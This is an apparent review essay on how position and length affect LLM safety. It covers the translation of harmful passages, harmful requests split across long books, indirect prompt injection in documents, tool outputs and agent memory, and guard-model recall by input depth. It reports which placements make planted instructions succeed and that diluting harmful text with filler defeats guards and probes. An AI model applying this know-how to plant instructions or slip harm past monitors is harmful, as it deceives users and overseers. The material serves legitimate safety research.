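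Refusing also causes practical problems. Some moderation systems translate posts before checking them for abuse, and *Translate, then Detect* (2025) warns that if the translation model declines toxic posts, many of them can go unchecked. Multilingual criminal courts need accurate versions of very unpleasant texts. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) separates outright refusals from added warnings and from answers that soften violent or sexual details without saying so. The softened answers could be the worst of these in court, because nobody would know that anything was missing.

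OpenAI's published rules allow its models to transform dangerous information that the user has supplied, but not to produce such information themselves, according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The exception is sexual content involving minors, which the models may not transform either. Chu and colleagues open with a request to translate weapon-making instructions, which these rules seem to allow.

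Part of the disagreement comes from using different texts. A translated question about toxic gas gives the reader no method, whereas Chu and colleagues used 1,357 passages that an uncensored model had written in answer to harmful questions. The rest of the disagreement depends on who wants the translation and why, which the model usually can't tell. The figures below count a faithful translation of a harmful passage as a harmful response, as Chu and colleagues do, though someone on the other side of the argument would call many of the same outputs correct.

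By that standard, harmful responses are common. Across nine models, 51% of translation requests produced one. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 36% of the time, averaged over nine kinds of harmless task, compared with 22% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models are not necessarily stricter about supplied text.

### One hateful passage among four harmless ones

To test the effect of position, Chu and colleagues shortened 94 hateful passages to about 100 tokens each. They combined each one with four harmless passages of similar length to make a document of about 500 tokens, and put the hateful passage in each of the five slots in turn. They then asked the model to translate the document into traditional Chinese. Two people judged every response, because automatic classifiers had proved unreliable when the amount and placement of harmful text varied.

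| Model | Harmful translations by slot |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | Most in the third slot, at 80.0% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Most in the fourth slot, at 51.1% |
| Gemma (7B) | Most in the middle, fewest in the last slot |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Most in the middle, fewest in the last slot |
| Vicuna (7B) | Fewer in the middle than in the first slot |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fewer in the middle than in the first slot |

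The results for Llama 3, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo match the version of the lost-in-the-middle hypothesis in which a model takes in enough of the text to use it but not enough to trigger a refusal. They don't fit a simple recency effect, which would have made harmful translations most common in the first slot, farthest from the answer. The low rates in the last slot resemble a recency effect, but the first slot was only about 400 tokens farther from the answer than the last, compared with nearly 20,000 tokens in the HarmBench test of direct requests.

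When the harmful passage was in the middle of the document, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced fewer harmful translations for a different reason. Chu and colleagues read the responses and found that the models had ignored the passage and translated the rest of the document, rather than refusing. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had the clearest U-shaped curve in the original retrieval experiment.

How strong is the evidence for a peak in the middle? Three of the five slots are in the middle, so with no position effect at all, a model's highest rate would still fall in one of them 60% of the time. Four models out of four would do so about 13% of the time. The case therefore depends on the size of the peaks, and Chu and colleagues give exact rates only for the two Llama models, with the rest in a graph. The margin of error on Llama 3's 80.0% is about 8 points either way. (That rate is impossible with 94 passages.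 It fits 90, the number used in another of their tests.)

Llama 3's rate is also surprising because it was the safest of the nine models in the main evaluation, with about two harmful responses per 100 hateful passages across all nine tasks combined. Position can't explain the whole jump to 80%, because the position test also used shorter passages, surrounded them with harmless text and relied on human judges.

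The effect was much weaker when the task was to write social media posts about an invented ethnic group on the same topic as the document. Llama 3, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo again gave harmful responses more often when the passage was in the middle, but only slightly. This task rarely produced harmful responses, with an average rate of 7% in the main evaluation. Translating a document requires reproducing the harmful passage, but a model can write new posts on the same topic without repeating the hateful content.

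### Skipping the passage or failing to refuse it

Chu and colleagues explain the opposite results as a trade-off. A passage in the middle is more likely to get past the model's safeguards, but the model is also more likely to overlook it. The trade-off can be written as a product:

harmful response rate = chance the passage is processed × chance it is not refused once processed

"Processed" here means that the model takes the passage in and would use it in its answer unless it refused. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the product behaves:

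| Invented model | Position of passage | Processed | Not refused once processed | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Start | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Strong safeguards | Middle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| No safeguards | Start | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| No safeguards | Middle | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Both models overlook a harmful passage in the middle of the document equally often. The model with strong safeguards also gets worse at detecting harm there because it attends less to the middle. This outweighs the effect of the skipped passages, so its rate of harmful responses rises from 38% to 48%. The model without safeguards never refuses, so overlooking passages only lowers its rate, from 95% to 60%.

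The refusal rates change even more. The model with strong safeguards refuses 57% of the time when the passage is at the start (0.95 × 0.60) and 12% when it is in the middle (0.60 × 0.20). Its refusal rate would therefore dip sharply in the middle, where its rate of harmful responses would have a modest peak.

With these invented numbers, only some models can have a peak in harmful responses in the middle. Even a model that never refused a passage there could not have a harmful response rate above 60%. At the start, its rate would exceed 60% if it let through more than 63% of the passages it processed (0.60 ÷ 0.95). A model this permissive must produce fewer harmful responses in the middle than at the start, however poorly it recognises harm in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this description. Without a prompt to check for harm, it rarely refused to translate a document, however much of the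 text was hateful.

For the stricter models, the explanation is plausible but only partly tested. Chu and colleagues do not report how often each model refused or skipped the passage in each slot. Llama 3's result limits the possibilities, since a product can't be larger than either of its factors. The model must have processed at least 80% of the passages in the third slot and refused at most 20% of those it processed. It evidently read the middle fairly well and still failed to refuse. Harmful translations became much rarer when Chu and colleagues told the models to check the text for harm first, so the models were able to recognise hate speech.

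Counting skipped passages separately from refusals would settle the question, and other work suggests that the difference can be large. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined small models that retrieved a web page and then had to answer in the page's language. Of 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful, only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

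The position test left out the newest models in the study, but a related test gives a hint about them. Chu and colleagues put a hateful passage second among four, with longer harmless passages around it, and placed a guard model in front of the translator. When the guard was Llama Guard 2, GPT-5.2 still gave harmful translations of 95.7% of the passages, so it must rarely have skipped or refused a passage in that slot. GPT-5.2 therefore lacked any protection that Vicuna got from overlooking the middle. The test used only one slot, so GPT-5.2 might have refused more often if the passage had come first or last.

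### Would the same happen in a long document?

Five hundred tokens is about a page of text. Two other tests by Chu and colleagues suggest what might happen in longer documents. In one, they kept the document at about 1,000 tokens, always put the hateful text at the start, and varied its share of the document. As that share fell from 100% to 10%, harmful translations rose by 49 points for Gemma, 34 for Llama 2, 32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for Llama 3. This fall in the harmful share is called dilution, and adding harmless text to a document causes it. A 100-token passage makes up 20% of a 500-token document but only 0.5% of a 20,000-token one, so models might refuse it even less often in the longer document, wherever it appears.

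The other test lengthened the input by repeating the same hateful passage. Most models' responses hardly changed, but harmful responses rose by up to 8 points for Llama 2 and 21 for Llama 3 as the input approached the maximum length these models could handle. Since every part of the input was hateful, the result is weak evidence of how models handle a single hateful passage in a long report.

Models also get worse at spotting harmful text as inputs get longer, even when they are told to look for it. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small models, including Llama 3, to list the harmful sentences in inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models found a smaller share of these sentences as the inputs grew. They generally did best with sentences near the beginning, though in longer inputs they sometimes did about as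 well with sentences in the middle. A model asked to translate a document isn't told to look for harmful text, so it would probably detect less of it.

The effect of length on skipping may depend on the task. A complete translation has to include every passage, but a summary of a long document leaves most of them out. Dilution could therefore make harmful translations more common and harmful summaries less common. Chu and colleagues did not test position with summaries.

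### What LongSafety can and can't show

LongSafety, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, has documents of the right length, but the harmful text is usually the request itself rather than part of the document. One test case pairs an article on mental health during the pandemic with a request to mock people in isolation.

The benchmark places the instruction both before and after the document, but the published results give only the share of cases that were safe in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score of 13.4% could mean that it was nearly always unsafe when the instruction came first and much safer when it came last, or it could equally mean that the order made no difference.

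The combined score does set an upper limit on the average of the two orders:

average safe rate per order ≤ (100% + rate of cases safe in both orders) ÷ 2

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the limit is 56.7%, below the 74.2% it scored without a document, so adding the document must have made it less safe. For Claude-3.5-haiku the limit is 88.9%, against 89.9% without a document, so nearly all of its apparent decline to 77.7% could come from the requirement to pass twice. That probably isn't the case, because the model would have to be safe in at least one order in every case, but the score is consistent with it.

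Lu and colleagues also describe two cases, one with Claude-3.5-haiku and one with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in which the model followed a harmful instruction placed before the document but responded safely when the instruction came after it. They suggest that the long text had drawn the models' attention away from the early instruction. These cases agree with the HarmBench results for direct requests, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

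Their test of length is more useful for judging whether results from short experiments apply to longer documents. They built documents of increasing length from the paragraphs most relevant to the sensitive subject. Safety in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply as documents grew to 500 words, then barely changed, even beyond 8,000 words. In the two Llama 3.1 models, it kept falling. A short test may therefore capture most of the loss in some models and understate it in others. These results concern the overall level of safety, not how it varies with position.

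### A harmful aim scattered through a book

The main experiment by Fu and colleagues is closer to the case of a harmful document. They split each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four pieces, scattered the pieces at random through a book, and asked the model to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. No piece stated the whole request, though in just over half of the sets at least one piece contained a hint of harm. The pieces could include technical details, so a model could often give a harmful answer largely by assembling them.

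These are the average shares of safe answers across the 15 models:

| How the harmful aim appeared | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces that complete each other | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces, each building on the last | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces with a missing link to infer | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the request caused most of the drop in safety. The same models gave safe answers every time when the full request appeared without book text, but splitting it lowered the rate of safe answers by 40 to 48 points before any book text was added. The first 16,000 tokens of book text lowered the rate by another 11 to 14 points, and going on to 64,000 tokens made almost no further difference. The models differed widely. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 was safe in 75% to 82% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42% to 58%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 2% to 14%,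 depending on how the request was split.

When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way, the three models they checked reassembled them correctly at least 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash reassembled them every time when there were two pieces in 64,000 tokens of text, but it gave a safe answer to only 2% of the harmful versions.

Often the model apparently didn't recognise that the pieces it had combined served a harmful aim. Fu and colleagues read GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning on 16,000-token inputs. When the model reasoned only briefly, it combined the pieces without identifying the aim as harmful in 73% of cases, compared with 13% when it reasoned longest.

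The distance between the pieces mattered for one of the two models tested. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b was safe in 79% of cases when the pieces were next to each other and in 58% when they were spread through the book. For GPT-oss-20b, the figures were 70% and 67%. Moving the pieces to a different region of the book had little effect on GPT-oss-120b.

That flat result is consistent with the peak in the middle that Chu and colleagues found. The question in the book experiment directed the model to the inserted facts, wherever they were, while an instruction to translate a document doesn't single out any passage. The harm also came from the combination of the pieces, so no single passage revealed it. A complete hateful passage in a 20,000-token document for translation would differ from both experiments. If models miss harm in the middle because they attend to it less, the peak should shrink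 in models that attend evenly to long texts, but the harmful response rate could end up high at every position.

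## Where in a document is an instruction planted by an outsider most likely to be obeyed?

Documents can also contain instructions planted by an outsider rather than the user. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in their CV for a screening model to shortlist them.

In most tests that compared positions, models obeyed planted instructions more often near the end of a text than near the start, though the gap ranged from almost nothing to over 30 percentage points. This seems to contradict the finding that models refuse direct harmful requests most often when those requests come at the end. Both results could arise because late text influences the answer more, but the simplest version of that explanation doesn't fit the data.

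### Noticing an instruction can lead to obedience

A direct harmful request is usually the only task in the prompt, and its wording reveals the harm, whereas a planted instruction competes with the user's task and may be worded like an ordinary request. For example, a planted request to approve a code change or add someone to a meeting is alarming only because it comes from the wrong person. A model that notices such an instruction may still carry it out.

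Planted instructions seldom fail because the model refuses them. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the same text in files, web pages and messages that agents read while doing ordinary work. When an attack failed even though the agent had read the instruction, GPT-4o ignored it 81.3% of the time, tried and failed to carry it out 18.0% of the time, and refused 0.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 refused in 33.2% of these failures and ignored the instruction in the rest.

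An agent that ignores an instruction may have overlooked it or may have recognised that it didn't come from the user, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines models' internals and finds that a signal marking text as an instruction can be present without controlling the agent's next action.

Obedience also depends on how well the instruction fits the user's task. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) tested agents that operate a browser or a whole computer by planting instructions on screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.67% of the time when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.67% of the time when asked to summarize them. Replying already involves sending messages, so an instruction to send something looks less out of place.

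### An early test with harmless questions

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, asked eight models to answer a question using web search results. They planted a second, harmless question in the results and told the models to ignore any instructions there. They measured how much accuracy on the user's question fell and how often the models answered the planted question instead.

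One experiment, using one of the study's four question sets, placed the planted question at the start, middle or end of the results. The five less robust models lost more accuracy the later the planted question came. The three most robust models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B, varied less with position but also did markedly worse when it came at the end.

In this set-up the user's question came before the search results, so a question planted at the end was also the last one the model read. When the user's question came after the results, most models resisted the planted question better, although GPT-3.5-Turbo did not. Being the last instruction may therefore matter as much as being at the end of the document. Three people labelled 100 responses from each model and found only occasional refusals from GPT-3.5-Turbo and none from the others.

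Two later tests also suggest that a planted instruction is most effective at the end. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools, found planted instructions most effective at the end of the text a tool returned. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added side tasks to the prompts of models that reason at length before answering. Accuracy on the main task fell by an average of 48.7% with the side task at the start, 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. This drop is weaker evidence than obedience itself, because a model can be distracted by the side task without completing it.

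### Long documents

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, used documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model had to review a paper, screen a CV, summarise an email thread or review a code change. The planted text posed as a message from someone in authority and asked for a particular result, such as approval of the code. The position test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 100 documents for each task, with these attack success rates:

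| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Only code review shows a large effect. The 34-point gap between front and end has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The 8-point gap for email could easily be due to chance, and CV screening can't show an effect because every attack succeeded.

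Success wasn't lowest in the middle in any of the four tasks, as it would have been if the model had overlooked instructions there. It also didn't rise steadily towards the end. In code review, 32 points of the 34-point increase came between the front and the middle, so the front was a weak position. The surrounding text also changed with position. In papers, for example, the instruction was placed in the introduction, the methods section or the conclusion, and it may fit better in some of these than in others.

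Adding harmless text did not make the model less obedient. In a separate test on paper review, attacks succeeded 92% of the time when the model saw only the abstract and 98% when it saw the full paper. The extra text also weakened the resistance of a version of Llama trained to resist planted instructions, raising the attack success rate from 0% to 78%.

### Files, web pages and tool responses

Guo and colleagues compared positions within the individual files, pages and messages that an agent reads. They counted only cases in which the agent had read the planted instruction, so files it never opened do not lower the rate of obedience.

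| Kind of work | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workplace apps | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use, such as banking and travel | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Planting an instruction at the end of a document is reportedly consistently more effective, but in coding the end beat the start by only 0.4 points. The clear advantage, 11.7 points, was in GPT-4o, an older model. As in code review, effectiveness did not dip noticeably in the middle.

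The kind of file mattered more than the position within it. On average, GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a project's documentation as when it appeared in code or data files. When the researchers attached the instruction to the user's prompt, GPT-5.4 carried it out every time for four of the seven harmful tasks. Web pages show similar differences. On one test site in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all the successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick came from the "About" section of a profile.

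*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined tool responses, which often consist of several fields, and found that planted instructions succeeded more often in later fields. The paper plots this result without listing the rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. Different fields also hold different kinds of text, which could account for part of the effect.

Instructions in the middle of a text can also succeed often, as attacks on an assistant's memory show. In these attacks, an outsider plants an instruction to store a false fact or a harmful rule, which then affects later sessions. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) put the instruction in the middle, and two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, stored the harmful rule in 73.7% and 66.9% of trials. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put theirs at the end of documents,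 and GPT-5.5 stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. The two projects used different models and wording, so the gap between these rates may not be due to position.

Real planted instructions may be in different places from the ones used in these tests. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. An agent that reads the page's code can see this text, but one that works from screenshots can't. Metadata tends to come near the top of the code, where planted instructions were less effective in most of the tests.

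### Early or late in a task

An agent typically reads one document, acts, and then reads another, so an instruction's position in a document does not alone determine when the agent reads it. The agent reads an instruction planted at the end of the first document before one planted at the start of the last.

In Mou and colleagues' tests, attacks worked better when the agent met the instruction at an earlier step, even though they also worked better in later fields. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, found a steep decline over the course of a task. GPT-4o-mini worked through 20 scenarios, each designed to need three tool calls, with the instruction planted in the result of a different call each time. Rashidi's counts of resisted and unread instructions make it possible to separate exposure from obedience:

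| Call that returned the instruction | Trials | Agent read it | Agent obeyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Attack success fell from 60% when the instruction was at the first tool call to 0% at the fourth, largely because the agent finished its task before reaching the instruction. When it did read the instruction, it obeyed in 12 of 18 trials at the first call and 2 of 7 at the third. That could be a real decline, but seven trials are too few to tell. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed, partly because it made fewer tool calls.

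Guo and colleagues ran a much larger test of reading order. GPT-5.4 read the four sources of information for one workplace task in all 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in total. The agent obeyed the planted instruction 6.8% of the time when it read the source containing it first, 3.5% when second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when fourth. The margins of error overlap, so reading order made little difference once the agent had read the instruction, though with rates this low the test could have missed a modest effect.

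In ToolHazard, too, instructions planted at early steps may be obeyed more often partly because agents are more likely to see them. ToolHazard plants instructions only at points that agents reached in harmless runs of the same task, but an agent can take a different route on another run and miss a later instruction. An early instruction also leaves the agent more steps in which to act on it.

In VPI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to instructions planted on a later screen, while Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to those on the first screen the agent saw, for example in the first email in the inbox. The comparison covered only the email and messaging parts of the benchmark, which have at most 69 test cases between them, and Sonnet 3.7's results on email varied widely between repeated runs. The difference could therefore be partly noise, but it is still a reason not to assume that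 every model responds to timing in the same way.

### Newer models

Position can make little difference for a model that almost never obeys a planted instruction. With the fixed wording that Guo and colleagues used throughout their position tests, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed less than 3% of the time in every kind of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 67.0% of the time in coding, so not all recent models are this resistant.

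Resistance to planted instructions may also be limited to familiar wording. In 30 test cases, GPT-5.4 never followed any of three standard attack texts, but it followed texts written by a specially trained attack model 33.3% of the time. The kind of request also matters. In LongPIBench, the message posing as an authority succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% when there was no planted text. Those instructions asked for a favourable verdict in a task the model was already doing, whereas the agents in the other study had to take a separate harmful action, such as transferring money. The LongPIBench position test used only Llama, so how position affects GPT-5.6 on these tasks is an open question.

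### Can one recency effect explain both refusal and obedience?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused direct harmful requests most often when they came at the end of a long prompt, but it obeyed instructions planted in a code change far more often when they were at the end than at the start.

One possible explanation is that text close to the answer has more influence on it. The model would then refuse when that text is openly harmful and obey when it looks ordinary. In the simplest version of this explanation, position affects how likely the model is to detect the request, but not how likely it is to refuse once it has detected it.

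Suppose that moving a harmful request from the start to the end raises a model's chance of noticing it from 50% to 90%, while the chance of refusing once it notices stays at 60%. Refusals rise from 30% (0.50 × 0.60) to 54% (0.90 × 0.60), but obedience also rises, from 20% (0.50 × 0.40) to 36% (0.90 × 0.40). Noticing alone can't explain Llama's results on direct requests, where harmful answers became rarer as refusals became more common.

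A modified version fits the results better. A direct request is the only task in the prompt, so a capable model will find and follow it even when it is far from the answer, but the tendency to refuse may weaken with distance. A planted instruction competes with the user's task, and the model may be more likely to follow it when it is close to the answer. If so, a late position strengthens whatever response the wording normally triggers. I find this plausible, but it was built to fit known results, so it needs tests that it could fail.

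The most direct test would be to plant openly harmful and ordinary-looking instructions at the same positions in the same documents. If the modified explanation is right, the model should refuse the harmful ones more often towards the end and obey the ordinary ones more often there. If it obeyed both more often at the end, without refusing more, the modified explanation would be wrong, and the difference between direct and planted requests would have to come from their role in the prompt. GPT-5.4 refuses planted instructions often enough to make this test possible.

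Another test would add harmless text after the planted instruction. If the instruction has an advantage because it is close to the answer, that advantage should shrink as more text is added. The code review results already fit this prediction poorly, since instructions in the middle succeeded almost as often as those at the end despite being much farther from the answer.

Placing the user's task after the document should also help the model resist a planted instruction, because the user's instruction is then closest to the answer. Li and colleagues found this in 2023 for most of their models, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the exception. The flat result for reading order is compatible with this explanation. An agent chooses an action after each document it reads, so even the first document is close to the model's output when the agent makes that choice.

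## Do models that screen long inputs for harm overlook the middle?

AI companies often use guard models to check users' prompts and chatbots' responses for harm. A guard's task is the same wherever the harmful text appears, so guards offer the fairest test of whether the lost-in-the-middle pattern extends to safety.

In the largest test, guard models on average missed harmful prompts in the middle of a long input much more often than those at the start or end. They caught harmful responses more often at the start than in the middle or at the end. In a smaller test, general-purpose models did worst when the harmful passage was at the end. Adding harmless text reduced detection more than moving the harmful passage did.

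### A harmful passage at five depths

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took short passages from 17 existing safety benchmarks and placed each one in English Wikipedia text. They first removed any Wikipedia text that a set of guards had flagged, so that only the passage could make an input unsafe. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at a depth of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Some passages were prompts, and others were responses, which the guard read together with the user's question.

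The results cover 15 guards, but two models appear twice, in a strict mode that counts borderline text as unsafe and a loose mode that doesn't. That leaves 13 distinct models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters each. Chen, Wu and Hu measured the effect of position by comparing unsafe recall, the share of unsafe passages that a guard flags, at the ends and in the middle:

gap = average recall at 0% and 100% − average recall at 25%, 50% and 75%

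For prompts, the gap grew from 6.67 points in the shortest inputs to 30.88 points at 16,384 words. For responses, it grew from 0.10 to 17.92 points.

The gap at the shortest length means little. A 100-word passage takes up much of a 256-word input, so changing its depth hardly moves it. The sample sizes also imply that each depth had different passages, with about 150 harmful prompts per combination of depth and length. Chance could explain most of a 6- or 7-point gap, but not most of a 31-point gap.

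### Prompts and responses have different curves

For prompts, recall was higher at both ends than in the middle, the U shape that the lost-in-the-middle hypothesis predicts. For responses, recall was highest at the start at every length and about the same at the end as in the middle, so the gap between the ends and the middle came almost entirely from the start. If recall at the end and in the middle had been equal at 16,384 words, recall at the start would have been about 36 points higher.

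Chen, Wu and Hu suggest that this follows from the chat template. A guard checking a prompt may look for instructions at both ends of the user's message, whereas one checking a response may look mainly at how the reply begins. They did not test this idea, and there is another possible reason. A harmful response at 0% depth comes straight after the question it answers, but at any other depth Wikipedia text separates the two, which may make the response harder to recognise as an answer to a harmful question.

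The advantage of the end also shrank for prompts in the longest inputs. Recall at 100% depth fell from 55.49% at 16,384 words to 31.27% at 32,768. Averaged over prompts and responses, the gap between the ends and the middle narrowed from 24.40 to 17.09 points. Average recall was still falling, so the gap did not narrow because the guards got better at detecting harm in the middle.

Technical failures probably account for part of the drop at the end. At 32,768 words, four of the guards produced output in the wrong format in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases, and Chen, Wu and Hu counted every such output as a wrong answer. Some inputs may also have been too long for the guards, since 32,768 English words come to roughly 43,000 tokens, more than a 32,000-token context window can hold. Software that cut off the excess would usually remove the end of the input, along with any harmful passage there. Such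 truncation would explain why the drop appears only at the greatest length, but it is an inference from the word counts. An ordinary position bias would more likely have had the opposite effect, because Veseli and colleagues found that late text kept its advantage as inputs approached the context window's limit.

### Some guards lose the middle and others lose everything

The guards differed so much that the average curve describes few of them well. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, Chen, Wu and Hu identify three patterns, which these seven guards illustrate:

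| Guard | Effect of position | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronReasoning-4B | Middle lost, gap of 44 points | 77.2% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Middle lost, gap of 38 points | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Middle lost, gap of 38 points | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | Robust | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
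| PolyGuard-7B | Robust | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | Near zero everywhere | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Near zero everywhere | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

WildGuard and ShieldGemma had almost no position effect in long inputs because they missed nearly all the harmful passages. By 16,384 words, ShieldGemma labelled every input safe. Guards like these lower the average position effect, so the average understates the effect in guards that do overlook the middle.

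NemotronReasoning and GuardReasoner write out reasons for their verdicts, yet they had two of the largest gaps. So written reasoning does not reliably keep models from overlooking harm in the middle of an input, although it was associated with more even scores in the retrieval tests by Li and colleagues.

The two robust guards also raised more false alarms than most. PolyGuard flagged about 33% of the safe passages in the shortest inputs and 22% in the longest, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard flagged about 20% at both lengths. Llama Guard 3 flagged under 2% of safe passages in the longest inputs, but it caught only 14.5% of the unsafe ones. A guard that flags text readily tends to have higher recall everywhere. For example, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 33.5% of unsafe passages at 32,768 words in strict mode and 10.3% in loose mode.

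All of these guards are fairly small, but *Classifier Context Rot* found a similar pattern in recent frontier models that screened very long records of AI agents' work. The models missed more harm as the records grew, and they did worst when the harm was in the middle.

### Dilution does more damage than position

As the inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall for unsafe passages fell from 76.04% to 25.10%. This average counts each of the 13 models once, using strict mode where a model offers a choice of modes. Recall for safe passages changed by only about a point on average, so the guards mostly became less likely to detect harm, not worse at labelling text in general.

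Adding harmless filler to an input makes it longer and also dilutes the harm, because a smaller share of the text is harmful. To separate the two effects, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set of inputs by repeating each unsafe passage until it filled the whole length. These inputs were just as long but contained no harmless filler.

| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
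| One unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| The unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

Length without dilution therefore accounted for about 18 points of the drop. If the two effects add up, the filler accounted for the other 33. Consistent with an effect from filler, guards caught 73.7% of harmful prompts when the harmful passage made up at least half the input, and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

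Repetition changes more than the share of harmful text, however. It gives the guard many chances to notice the same passage and puts copies at both ends, where recall is better. Some of the 33 points could thus be due to position. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Two of the five depths are at the ends and three are in the middle, so:

recall at the ends ≈ average recall + 0.6 × gap

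recall in the middle ≈ average recall − 0.4 × gap

At 32,768 words, this gives a recall of about 35% at the ends and 18% in the middle. Even at the ends, guards caught only about half as many passages as they did with repetition. Position accounts for roughly 10 points of the 42-point gap between the two kinds of input at that length. Applying the same formulas to the shortest inputs suggests that lengthening the input lowered recall by about 43 points at the ends and 56 in the middle.

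The type of filler made less difference. Recall was 1.73 to 4.45 points higher when the Wikipedia text was on the same subject as the passage. Shah and colleagues found that on-topic filler made Llama more likely to comply with a harmful request, so the same kind of text may make a chatbot less safe while slightly improving a guard's recall. When Chen, Wu and Hu replaced the Wikipedia text with real chats, computer code or Chinese text, recall for six of the guards still fell by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest inputs.

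Other work confirms that harmless text weakens screening. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding retrieved documents to a user's query changed guards' verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, mostly for the worse, and in 24% of cases for Llama Guard 4. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) also reports that existing guards get worse on long responses.

### How dilution can occur without a position effect

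A simpler kind of screening tool shows how dilution can work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One common type of probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

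probe score = sum of the token scores ÷ number of tokens

Suppose the probe flags an input when the average token score is above zero, and each harmful token scores 10 and each harmless one −1. With 100 harmful tokens and 400 harmless ones, the average is (1,000 − 400) ÷ 500 = 1.2, so the probe flags the input. With the same 100 harmful tokens and 19,900 harmless ones, the average is (1,000 − 19,900) ÷ 20,000, or about −0.95, so the probe does not flag it.

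The order of the tokens does not affect this average, so the probe misses the harmful text wherever it is. Real token scores can depend on earlier text, which could add a position effect. Guard models do not simply average their tokens, but Chen, Wu and Hu found that their attention to the unsafe passage fell as the filler grew.

### A guard and a chatbot can have different weak spots

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied most often with direct harmful requests at the start of a long prompt, where guards detect them relatively well. A request succeeds only if the guard misses it and the chatbot then complies. If the two fail independently:

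chance of success = chance the guard misses it × chance the chatbot complies

If a hypothetical guard misses 40% of harmful requests at the start of an input and 70% in the middle, and a chatbot complies with 60% at the start and 45% in the middle, together they let through 24% at the start and 31.5% in the middle. The combined system is therefore weaker in the middle, even though the chatbot alone is weaker at the start.

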